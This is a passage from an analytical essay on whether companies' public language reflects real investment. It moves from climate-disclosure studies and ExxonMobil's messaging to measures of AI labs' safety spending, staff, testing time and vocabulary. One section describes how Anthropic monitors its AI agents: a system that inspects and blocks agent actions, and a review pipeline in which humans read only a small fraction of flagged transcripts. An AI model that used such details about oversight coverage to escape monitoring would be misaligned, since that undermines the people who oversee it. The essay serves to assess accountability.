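The most encouraging result comes from earnings calls, where managers present results to investors and take questions. In *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (2022, last revised March 2026), Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues studied 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024. They estimated how much each company would talk about climate given its ordinary characteristics, then compared that with how much it did. Companies that talked more than expected went on to cut their carbon dioxide emissions.

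The relation was strongest for unscripted answers and in industries where the technology for quick cuts already existed. In energy and other industries where cuts are difficult, they came only over longer periods, which the study interprets as slow progress more than greenwashing. Share prices tended to fall after unexpected climate talk, especially in energy companies' prepared remarks. Investors seem to have taken it as news of expensive changes. Signalling theory explains why managers are easier to believe when they say something their listeners don't want to hear.

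This is consistent with the results for the cheap-talk index. Dzieliński and colleagues measured how much managers chose to say, often without a script, while the index measures how vague the commitments in a written report are. A company could talk about climate more than its rivals, make mostly specific commitments and cut its emissions, which would fit both results.

Comparisons of companies' climate language had to adjust for company characteristics, because the amount a company says about climate partly reflects how large its climate problem is. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of text-based methods, reviews studies that found that companies that emit more also tend to disclose more. One of those studies found that companies that had broken environmental rules published reports with more environmental content, a more positive tone and harder-to-read prose than companies with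 clean records. Comparisons of AI labs could need a similar adjustment, since the labs with the most capable models have the most dangers to describe.

Some companies also describe what they do without promising anything. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which uses language models to code companies' climate statements, found that 86.5% of firms made explicit commitments. Of those that made none, 42.9% still gave specific, verifiable information about their climate actions. Someone who searched only for promises would underrate these companies, as happens with greenhushing.

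Some researchers combine words and conduct in a single number. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) uses an Emissions-to-Talk Index, with 13,410 observations, to study how companies borrow. A change in such an index does not show whether the emissions or the talk changed, but the paper also reports estimates that do not use the ratio.

### Four oil companies

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared words, pledges and money at four companies from 2009 to 2020. They measured words by counting 39 keywords in each annual report and dividing the count by the report's length. The keywords covered climate change, emissions, clean energy and the transition away from fossil fuels.

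To measure strategy, the researchers scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for concrete actions. A company got +1 for a pledge or action that supported a move to clean energy, −1 for one that worked against it, and 0 if its reports contained no evidence either way.

To measure investment, the researchers collected figures on production, reserves, sales, earnings and capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as wells and wind farms. They took the oil and gas figures from the companies' annual reports. None of the four companies consistently published its clean energy spending, so the researchers got those figures from outside organisations.

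The European companies' wording changed a great deal. Shell's mentions of "low-carbon energy" and its variants rose from 59 to 503, and BP's use of words about the transition rose from 50 to 418. Chevron used the word "climate" 45 times in twelve years, while BP used it 171 times in 2020 alone. ExxonMobil's figures are hard to interpret because it published only short summary reports in every year except 2020. Keywords made up a larger share of these summaries, so its score fell in 2020, when it published a full report.

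Pledges grew too, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but actions lagged well behind them in most years, and some contradicted them. In its 2019 annual report, BP pledged to shift investment away from oil and gas, but in the same year it added 58,000 square kilometres to the area where it could explore for them. Shell said it would not enter new areas for exploration after 2025, then expanded its undeveloped acreage by about 38,000 square kilometres in 2020. It had also pledged to spend $1–2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020, but published a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion.

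| Company | Wording in annual reports, 2009–2020 | Low-carbon share of capital spending, 2010 to third quarter of 2018 | Oil and gas business |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Transition words up from 50 to 418 | Over 2% | Share of capital spending up from about 50% in 2018 to 67% in 2020 |
| Shell | "Low-carbon energy" up from 59 to 503 | 1.33% | Production up about 25% from 2015 to 2020 |
| Chevron | "Climate" used 45 times in all | About 0.2% | Gas production up about 40% from 2016 to 2020 |
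| ExxonMobil | Not comparable across years | About 0.2% | Production down about 17% from 2011 to 2020 |

Li and colleagues conclude that none of the four companies was moving to a clean-energy business and that accusations of greenwashing were well founded. The conclusion leaves out that, by their own figures, the European companies wrote more about clean energy than the American ones and also gave it a share of their spending at least five times as large. A reader could therefore have used the annual reports to tell which group spent a larger share on clean energy, but not to judge how large that share was or how fast a company was changing. BP's share was still only about 2%, and its business was not changing at anything like the rate of the eightfold rise in its transition words.

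The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. The clean-energy spending figures are totals for the whole period and stop in 2018, before BP and Shell made their largest pledges, so they can't show whether spending rose as the companies talked more about climate. BP's heavier spending on oil and gas in 2019 and 2020 came partly from projects it had been planning since 2016. If energy companies take years to act on what they say, as Dzieliński and colleagues found, a study that ends in 2020 would miss much of any response to pledges made in 2019.

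Another weakness of the action scores is that they come from the companies' own reports. A company that continued a policy but did not mention it that year got 0, the same as one that had no policy, so greenhushing counts as inaction. Real outcomes can also change for reasons unrelated to priorities. ExxonMobil, which showed little interest in a transition, was the only one of the four companies whose production steadily fell, and Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the market.

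How small an investment looks also depends on what it is compared with. *The influence of share buybacks on ill-health and health inequity* compares clean-energy spending with the money companies returned to shareholders. ExxonMobil spent an estimated $318 billion on buying back shares between 2002 and 2021, and about $10 billion on what it calls lower-emission energy. This comparison helps show a company's priorities, because it could have spent the money on either.

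### ExxonMobil and its audiences

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what the company told different audiences about the same facts. They examined 187 documents, including internal memos, scientific papers, other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and *New York Times* "advertorials", which are advertisements in the style of opinion articles.

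One author read every document and coded whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Other codes covered whether it was serious and whether it could be solved. Both authors separately coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed 93% of the time on passages about whether climate change was real and human-caused. Because doubt was reasonable in the early years, they did not count doubts about warming against the company up to 1990, or doubts about the human cause up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, reached its conclusions on the two questions in those years.

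| Kind of document | Number that took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. One from 1997 said that "the science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that could harm economies. Two years earlier, an industry primer that Mobil helped write rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing.

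The figure for internal documents depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. Most of these documents also date from before 1990, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the difference in dates could explain part of the contrast. But we would expect doubt to fall over time as the science grew firmer, and the company's scientific papers contradicted its advertorials in the same years. The difference between audiences is too large for either the allowance or the dates to explain.

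ExxonMobil rejected the study at once. A spokesman called it "inaccurate and preposterous" and said the company's statements had been consistent with its understanding of the science, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study says ExxonMobil misled public about dangers of climate change*. The company also denied having suppressed research. Supran and Oreskes pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had not accused it of that.

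Vijay Swarup, a vice president of the company, gave a more detailed reply in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Swarup argued that the study had confused two companies. Before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, many of the advertorials were Mobil's and much of the internal research was Exxon's, so a discrepancy between them would not show that one company had contradicted itself. Swarup also objected that the study covered less than 3% of the advertorials and that the environmental group Greenpeace had selected them.

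The objection about the merger was reasonable and led to better evidence. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that they had attributed each advertorial to the right company. They examined 1,448 advertisements and found that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so a small sample was to be expected. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that discussed warming from fossil fuels and possible restrictions on their use. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

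Swarup also cited a review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* quotes the review as finding "numerous fundamental and fatal flaws." ExxonMobil had paid for the review. Neuendorf disclosed this in the review, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, but Supran and Oreskes complain that Swarup did not disclose it in his comment. Supran and Oreskes's original study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund.

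A paid critic can still be right, and the method has one clear weakness. The only coders were the two authors, who knew what they were testing and could presumably tell an advertisement from a scientific paper. Independent coders would have made the result more reliable, but to overturn it they would have had to disagree with the authors about most of the advertorials.

The case shows how much wording can vary with the audience alone. Someone who compared an Exxon research paper with a later Mobil advertorial might have concluded that scientific opinion in the industry had shifted. A reader trying to detect a real change at an AI lab would have to compare documents the lab wrote for the same audience, such as successive system cards.

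### Tests from other fields

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) comes closest to testing whether a change in wording is informative in itself. The study scored how similar American companies' quarterly and annual filings were to the same companies' filings from a year earlier. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their wording least, and bet against those that changed it most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard risk models predicted. Changes in wording also helped predict profits and bankruptcies. Share prices did not react when the filings came out, which suggests that few investors had compared the texts.

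The method worked because companies usually reuse last year's filing. When repetition is normal and a misleading omission can lead to a lawsuit, an edit probably means something has happened. Anthropic, by contrast, revises its safety framework so often that an edit to it is not unusual. *Lazy Prices* also shows that changed wording can predict business results, but this is not evidence that the wording reveals a change in priorities.

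*Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) compared what listed American companies said about diversity with the make-up of their workforces. Some companies said far more than their record would suggest. These companies were more likely to break discrimination law, yet they received better scores from agencies that rate firms on social and environmental performance, and attracted more money from funds that consider such scores. If people who rate AI labs rely on what the labs publish, they could create the same incentive for labs to overstate their commitment to safety.

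*The Grammar of Decoupling* (Crilly, Hansen and Zollo, 2016) found that, in sustainability reports, companies that had put their policies into practice wrote about them differently from companies that had not. This suggests that wording can unintentionally reveal something about a company's conduct. But the researchers first had to know which companies had followed through, and nobody has a comparable list of AI labs from which to learn what sincere safety language looks like.

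### What made these tests possible

The best of these studies checked companies' language against a separate record of their conduct, such as emissions or oil companies' audited accounts. Emissions data are imperfect, because companies report some figures and data firms estimate others, but they are measured in tonnes and are easy to compare. There was no such record of oil companies' spending on clean energy, so even a careful study could not show whether that spending matched their statements from year to year.

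There is no comparable record for AI safety. Accounting rules do not require labs to report safety investment separately, and safety has no standard unit of measurement like the tonne for emissions.

The statistical studies also covered many companies, so researchers could compare firms in the same industry and year and remove influences that affected all of them, such as a new law or a fall in the oil price. Twelve AI companies had a safety framework in December 2025. With one observation from each, the correlation between wording and investment would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the 11,237 observations that Bingler and colleagues had for emissions, a correlation of about 0.02 would be enough if the observations were independent. Most of the relationships in this literature are weak, and a study of twelve labs would miss them.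 Adding more years would help less than one might expect, because successive documents from the same lab share much of their text.

Standard reports matter because a change of format can look like a change of attitude, as it did in ExxonMobil's summaries. Annual reports come out on a fixed schedule and cover much the same subjects each year. AI labs' disclosures are only partly standardized, because California's rules leave the format and much of the detail to each lab.

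Even with all of these, a researcher would need to know how long investment takes to follow a public statement. A lab can take a year to deliver the extra computing power it promised its safety team. A researcher who compared the promise with the same year's figures would wrongly conclude that it was empty. One who waited several years might credit the promise with an increase that came from the lab's general growth. Climate researchers have long series of annual figures, so they can try several delays and see which fits best. For AI labs, researchers can currently only compare the few resource figures with known dates to what the lab was saying at the time.

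## What is known about the resources labs give to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety research used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during one week in July. This is the best figure so far for judging a lab's wording. For the other large labs, the public has a columnist's count of safety staff, a newspaper report about testing time, and estimates of total compute that don't separate out safety.

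### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published the figure a few days after Dario Amodei called on the leading labs to slow AI development together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the release as groundwork for such a slowdown. The release covered how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how closely the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how it divides its compute. Anthropic chose to track compute because the split shows where a developer concentrates its efforts, and because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

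Anthropic estimates that 6% of the compute it used for research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The research and development total leaves out compute used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it excludes work that made models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model.

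Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly measure how much effort goes into safety. This is plausible. A team studying whether a model deceives its users can learn a lot from a few thousand conversations with a finished model, while the team training the next model may use a large part of the company's chips for weeks. But a lab that gave safety 1% of its compute could make the same argument, so the argument doesn't show that 6% is enough.

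When Anthropic counted only the research and development that AI itself carries out, safety's share was about 12%. The share is probably higher in this count because it leaves out the largest training runs, which would support the company's explanation for safety's low share. The figure also suggests that this explanation will weaken if AI agents do more of the safety research, because that research will then need more compute.

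There is some reason to believe the figure. A lab that wanted to impress people could have included the mixed work and announced a larger number, especially since OpenAI had promised in 2023 to give 20% of its compute to one safety effort. But Anthropic chose both the week and the definition. It describes the measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their work would include checking numbers like this one.

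The same release describes safety work that is hard to express as a percentage. One system inspects agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. IT之家 reports that another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, with about 50 of the most urgent going to human reviewers. People therefore read roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. That could mean the software sorts the transcripts well, or that Anthropic has too few reviewers. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the unread ones.

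### What 6% could be worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates what Anthropic spends on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the July week. Suppose all of that had gone to research and development, and safety had kept its July share for the whole quarter. Safety research would then have received just under

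6% × $10 billion = $0.6 billion,

or about $46 million a week.

The true figure must be lower than $0.6 billion, because Anthropic also spends heavily on inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Epoch AI estimates, based on reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Training, which Epoch AI treats as the cost of research compute, was about 60% of the total. The same split in the third quarter of 2026 would reduce the figure to about $360 million.

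But the split between research and serving customers has probably changed. Epoch AI's inference figure for 2025 assumes that serving customers cost 60% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and 60% of that is $10.1 billion, more than its whole compute bill. Serving customers must therefore have cost less than 60% of revenue that quarter, but these figures don't show how much less. If research took only 40% of compute spending, safety research would have received about $240 million.

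Anthropic's total spending on safety could be higher than any of these amounts, which leave out salaries, safety classifiers and work with mixed benefits. The amounts also assume that one week in July was typical of the quarter. They still limit what the company could truthfully say about safety research as it defined it. For example, a claim to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on such research that quarter would contradict its own percentage unless that week was very unusual.

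The amounts are still large by the standards of a few years ago. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Its safety researchers may now use as much compute in a quarter, measured in dollars, as the whole company used in all of 2023. Safety's share of compute could still have fallen a great deal since then, but Anthropic has not published an earlier share to compare.

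One week cannot show a trend, partly because the total changes with the company's training schedule. Suppose safety research steadily uses 6 units of compute while everything else uses 94, including 40 for a large training run. If those 40 units go to customers or sit idle when the run ends, the research total falls to 60 and safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although safety research still uses 6 units. A figure from that week could make the lab look much more committed to safety than one from the month before. A second figure from Anthropic, calculated the same way over a longer period, would be more useful for testing the company's safety language than a more precise version of the first.

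### Staff

Headcounts cover more labs but are less reliable. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) gives what it calls a rough estimate of how AI companies are staffed. It concludes that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems.

*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employed more than 11,000 people, of whom Olson counted about 373, or 3.4%, working full-time on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

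Mentat objects that the count never defines what it measures. The objection matters because the main difficulty is deciding whom to include. If, besides the 373, another 300 people at these labs spent half their time on safety, counting them as 150 full-time staff would raise the share to 4.8%. If the labs also had 1,000 people working on security, misuse and policy, adding them would raise it to almost 14%. Both staff numbers are invented, but every large lab has people in these positions, and a lab and its critics could each choose the count that suits them.

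The denominator is also a problem, because the 11,000 covers all employees, including salespeople and accountants. If a lab hired a thousand salespeople, its safety share would fall even if it lost no safety researchers. Safety's share of research staff would be a better guide to priorities, since research managers decide whether the next hire works on safety or something else.

Even so, some differences are too large for definitions to explain, such as the one between xAI's two or three people and OpenAI's 200. The count is therefore useful for finding labs with almost no dedicated safety staff, but much less useful for ranking the others.

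There is even less information for comparing labs on compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so each percentage point of that budget is about $500 million. For Google DeepMind, even the total is uncertain, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI estimates the lab's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Even if Google announced how many chips its safety researchers used, an estimate of their share of the lab's compute could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

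| Lab | Total compute | Safety's share of research compute | Full-time safety staff, estimate of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About 6% in one week of July 2026 | About 170 together with Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion committed for 2026 | Undisclosed | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Undisclosed | About 170 together with Anthropic |
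| xAI | Probably the smallest of the five leading labs in 2025 | Undisclosed | Two or three |

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of how much work gets done. IT之家 reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. If the same is happening in safety research, a lab with a flat headcount may be doing more of it than before. But its other teams have the same help, and if output per person rises equally across teams, safety work does not grow relative to the work that makes models more dangerous.

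Job advertisements might reveal a change sooner than headcounts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a researcher could count safety vacancies each week and compare them with what each lab was publishing at the time. The counts would reflect planned rather than actual hiring. A vacancy may stay open for months because suitable people are scarce, and one posting may cover several jobs.

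Labs also move people and money between safety projects, which an outsider can mistake for a cut. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September. It said it was moving the resources to another of its published goals, where it expected a greater safety benefit. If that explanation is right, someone who tracked only the deadline would have wrongly recorded a fall in safety investment. But Anthropic made the change ten days before the deadline, when it must have known whether it would meet it, and gave no staffing or spending figures that would let a reader check the explanation.

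### Testing time

The main public evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to the newspaper, while some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The report relied largely on anonymous sources who knew the process.

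OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it was confident in its methods. It thus accepted that testing took less time and disputed only what that means. Automation could well explain much of the change, since software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, work that people once did by hand.

However, automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is typical, a week of testing would miss such capabilities, however quickly the known tests ran. This is a stronger criticism than the drop in testing days alone, because it identifies a benefit of the longer testing period.

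Comparisons with GPT-4 also tend to make later testing look inadequate, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models and OpenAI released few major models at the time. Labs now release models much more often, and each may differ only slightly from the last. A lab that releases one model a year and tests it for 24 weeks spends as much time testing as one that releases eight and tests each for three weeks. Whether the second lab is less careful depends on how much each model differs from the one before and whether its testers carry over what they learned.

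The length of a testing period also depends on which version of the model it is counted from. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model, not the final one, and that the company considered these practically identical to what it released. A lab and its critics can give different numbers for the same launch, because counting from the first early version gives a longer period than counting from the final one. The gap between versions also matters because further training can change what a model is able to do.

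California's disclosure rules don't require labs to report testing time, so it becomes public only when a lab chooses to report it or a tester complains. Complaints are more likely when time is short, so the known cases probably make testing look more rushed than it usually is. But a lack of complaints doesn't show that testers had enough time, since they may depend on the lab for access to its next model.

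### Money for outside work

Grants are easier to verify than compute or staff time, because the recipient can confirm the amount. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second donation of $20 million to Public First Action, which educates the public about AI and works with politicians of both parties on safeguards. The two donations total $40 million, slightly less than the upper bound on the cost of one week of Anthropic's safety research compute.

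People who expect AI to become safer mainly through regulation could reasonably count all $40 million as safety investment, but those who define safety as research would count none of it and might add that a company has commercial reasons to influence the rules it will have to follow. Anthropic says the money is only for education and policy work and cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate.

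In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced a $10 million grant programme for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A share of that sum can pay for years of work by a university group, but a lab that plans to spend $50 billion on compute in a year would spend the full $10 million in less than two hours. Even generous grants are therefore weak evidence of a large lab's priorities, because it can afford them without giving up anything it wants.

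### How the definition moves the figure

Anthropic's rule for mixed work resembles one that outside researchers have since proposed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to log and classify every job run on their chips, then publish the totals after an independent auditor verifies them. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.

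The proposal gives a hypothetical company disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4%, and classifiers that watch for misuse another 4%. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. This single allocation can produce many different figures for safety's share, depending on what is counted. The last row of the table also assumes that a quarter of the capabilities research makes models safer.

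| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research with no capabilities benefit | All compute | 4% |
| Research with no capabilities benefit | Research compute | 6% |
| The same, plus classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |
| The same, plus a quarter of capabilities research | Research and classifier compute | 33% |

A spokesperson for this imaginary company could say that a third of its research and monitoring compute makes AI safer, while a critic describing the same week could say that 4% of its compute goes to safety. The 6% in the second row happens to match Anthropic's figure, so a competitor that announces 30% is not necessarily doing five times as much.

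In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) favour a strict rule to limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. The rule has to work even when companies relabel their projects to get around it. Westover and Sheffield consider it much worse to miss capabilities work than to include some work that doesn't speed up AI. They also accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track exactly which activities improve capabilities.

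Excluding work that also makes models more capable is sensible for a limit on capabilities, but what remains is a poor measure of safety investment. Training a model to be honest may be among the most valuable safety work a lab does, but a strict rule would exclude it if it also made the model more capable. A lab could raise its official safety share by moving researchers from such work to a project with no commercial use and little effect on safety.

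A share can also rise sharply because a lab does less of something else. In a second example from Larsen and Dean, the company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises other research from 4% to 11%. The other research then rises from 6% to 37% of research compute, although the amount of compute it receives less than triples. The company would have accepted slower progress, which is a form of safety investment, but most of the increase in the share would come from the cut.

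Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, measures progress on safety against goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Goals like this describe what the public wants from safety work. But progress towards them does not show how much a lab invested, because a lab can spend heavily on a hard problem and get nowhere, or benefit from a discovery made elsewhere.

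If a lab always left work that serves both safety and capabilities out of its safety figures, those figures could still show whether safety's share was rising or falling, but only if the mix of projects stayed roughly the same and the lab had no reason to relabel them. A legal cap on capabilities research would give every lab a reason to relabel projects as safety, and published safety shares could then rise without any change in the research.

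## Counting words and topics in lab posts and papers

Some researchers count how often a lab uses words such as "safe" and "risk" in its posts and papers. Others sort posts or papers by topic and calculate the share about safety. These counts show clear trends, but most could have arisen without any change in safety investment.

### Ten years of OpenAI's vocabulary

The longest series covers OpenAI. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the News and Research pages of OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and 180 research papers and reports. They wanted to learn how OpenAI used "ethics" and related words, and what this suggested about its practice.

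The researchers grouped words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and totaled the mentions of each concept by year. They also looked for themes without a word list, using a program to group common two- and three-word phrases with similar meanings. They then read every article that used "ethics" or a variant of it, and every article OpenAI had tagged as about safety, to see how the words were used.

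The table gives their counts for the website. The last column is a further calculation from their figures, dividing the count for "alignment" by the count for "safe". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Year | "Safe" | "Risk" | "Alignment" | "Ethics" | "Alignment" per "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (December) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
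| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 3 | 0.06 |

OpenAI's articles mentioned "alignment" 57 times and "safe" 64 times in 2022, a ratio of 0.89. In 2024 they mentioned "alignment" 40 times and "safe" 687 times, a ratio of 0.06. This fifteenfold drop comes mostly from mentions of "safe", which grew almost elevenfold, while mentions of "alignment" fell by only 30%. The drop in the ratio therefore doesn't show that OpenAI lost interest in alignment.

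The choice of starting year matters even more. From 2018 on, the ratio was between 0.04 and 0.17 in every year except 2022. A few long posts about alignment research could have produced that year's 57 mentions. A comparison that starts from 2019 instead shows "alignment" gaining slightly on "safe" by 2024.

### What distorts the yearly counts

A company that publishes more will use almost every word more often. The table has no yearly totals for all words, so it can't show whether safety took up more of OpenAI's writing. If the company's new articles came to 100,000 words in 2022 and a million in 2024 (both figures are invented), the rate for "safe" would have barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.69 mentions per thousand words. If output had only doubled, to 200,000 words, the rate would have risen more than fivefold, to 3.4.

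*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted AI safety papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The number rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. But the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2020, so safety's share rose only about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

A simpler problem is that the 2025 figures stop in July. At the same monthly pace, the full year would have had about 322 × 12/7 = 552 mentions of "safe", down 20% from 687. The raw count of 322 makes the fall look like more than half. The estimate assumes that OpenAI writes about safety evenly through the year, but one big product launch in the autumn could change the total.

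Words also change their meaning. In 2017, OpenAI was writing mostly about reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by trial and error, in which a "policy" is the rule a program follows to choose its next action. By 2024, the word mostly appeared in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". It appeared 143 times in OpenAI's articles in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, so a reader who had only the yearly totals would think that OpenAI cared more about public policy when it was a small research group. Wilfley and colleagues caught the shift because they looked at phrases as well as single words.

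Product names cause a similar problem. "Safe" jumped to 121 mentions in 2019 and fell to 27 in 2020. Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training programs to avoid accidents, came out in 2019, and every use of its name added to the count, so the drop does not by itself show a collapse in attention to safety. In 2024, the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also added to the count.

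Tags, the labels a website puts on its articles, are no more stable. OpenAI first tagged its 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment", and later as just "Safety". Wilfley and colleagues discovered this in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Anyone counting alignment posts by tag would have recorded a decline caused only by the edited label. Tag counts and word counts can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's News page had 13 articles tagged "Safety" in 2023 and 10 in 2024, while mentions of "safe" across the site rose by 79%.

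The researchers took their counts from the website as it stood in 2025 and used archived copies only for spot checks. The counts therefore miss any article that OpenAI had deleted by then and include any later edits under the original date. If OpenAI had removed some of its older safety posts, the rise in "safe" would look steeper than it was.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Wilfley and colleagues say they found "significant ethics washing" at OpenAI. They argue that the company recast ethics in the narrower terms of safety and alignment, which favours technical staff and compliance work and pushes aside questions of justice and the people affected by AI.

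They have good evidence for one claim, that OpenAI presents its work to the general public in terms of safety and risk, and hardly ever in terms of ethics. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces a new chief compliance officer, whose former job title at Uber included the word. Of 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven use "ethics" in the text.

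However, the word "ethics" was absent from OpenAI's articles until 2019 and appeared more often in 2024 than in any other year, so the counts don't show the company moving away from ethics. OpenAI never used much ethics vocabulary on its website, so it had little there to absorb.

More importantly, a charge of ethics-washing needs evidence of conduct, and the study has no figures on OpenAI's staff, spending, testing or release decisions. Wilfley and colleagues implicitly acknowledge this when they call for research on how companies' statements correspond with their technical practices. "Ethics-washing" is also an odd term for the charge because the word "ethics" is rare, and a company that wanted to use ethics as cover would presumably mention it.

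They could reply that "safety" now serves the purpose that "ethics" served for other technology firms. That is plausible, and one way to test it is to check whether OpenAI's safety work grew along with its use of the word. In 2024, the peak year for "safe", the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which was set up to work on controlling AI more capable than people. But the end of one team doesn't show how much safety work the rest of the company was doing, and the word counts don't measure that either.

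The comparison between articles and papers is more informative. "Ethics" or a variant appears in 17.2% of OpenAI's publications, against 3.8% of its web articles. Part of the difference must come from length, because a long paper has more chances to include any given word. Two of the three papers that mention ethics most were also joint work with outsiders, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners encourage the subject. As with ExxonMobil, the company's vocabulary depended on its readers. If OpenAI moved some of its writing from papers to blog posts, "ethics" would become rarer in its output even if nobody there changed their mind about the subject.

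### Classifying titles at three labs

Sorting documents by topic avoids some of the problems with counting single words. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) sorts 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index of publications. Finke wanted to check a belief common among people who work on AI safety, that Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than OpenAI or DeepMind does.

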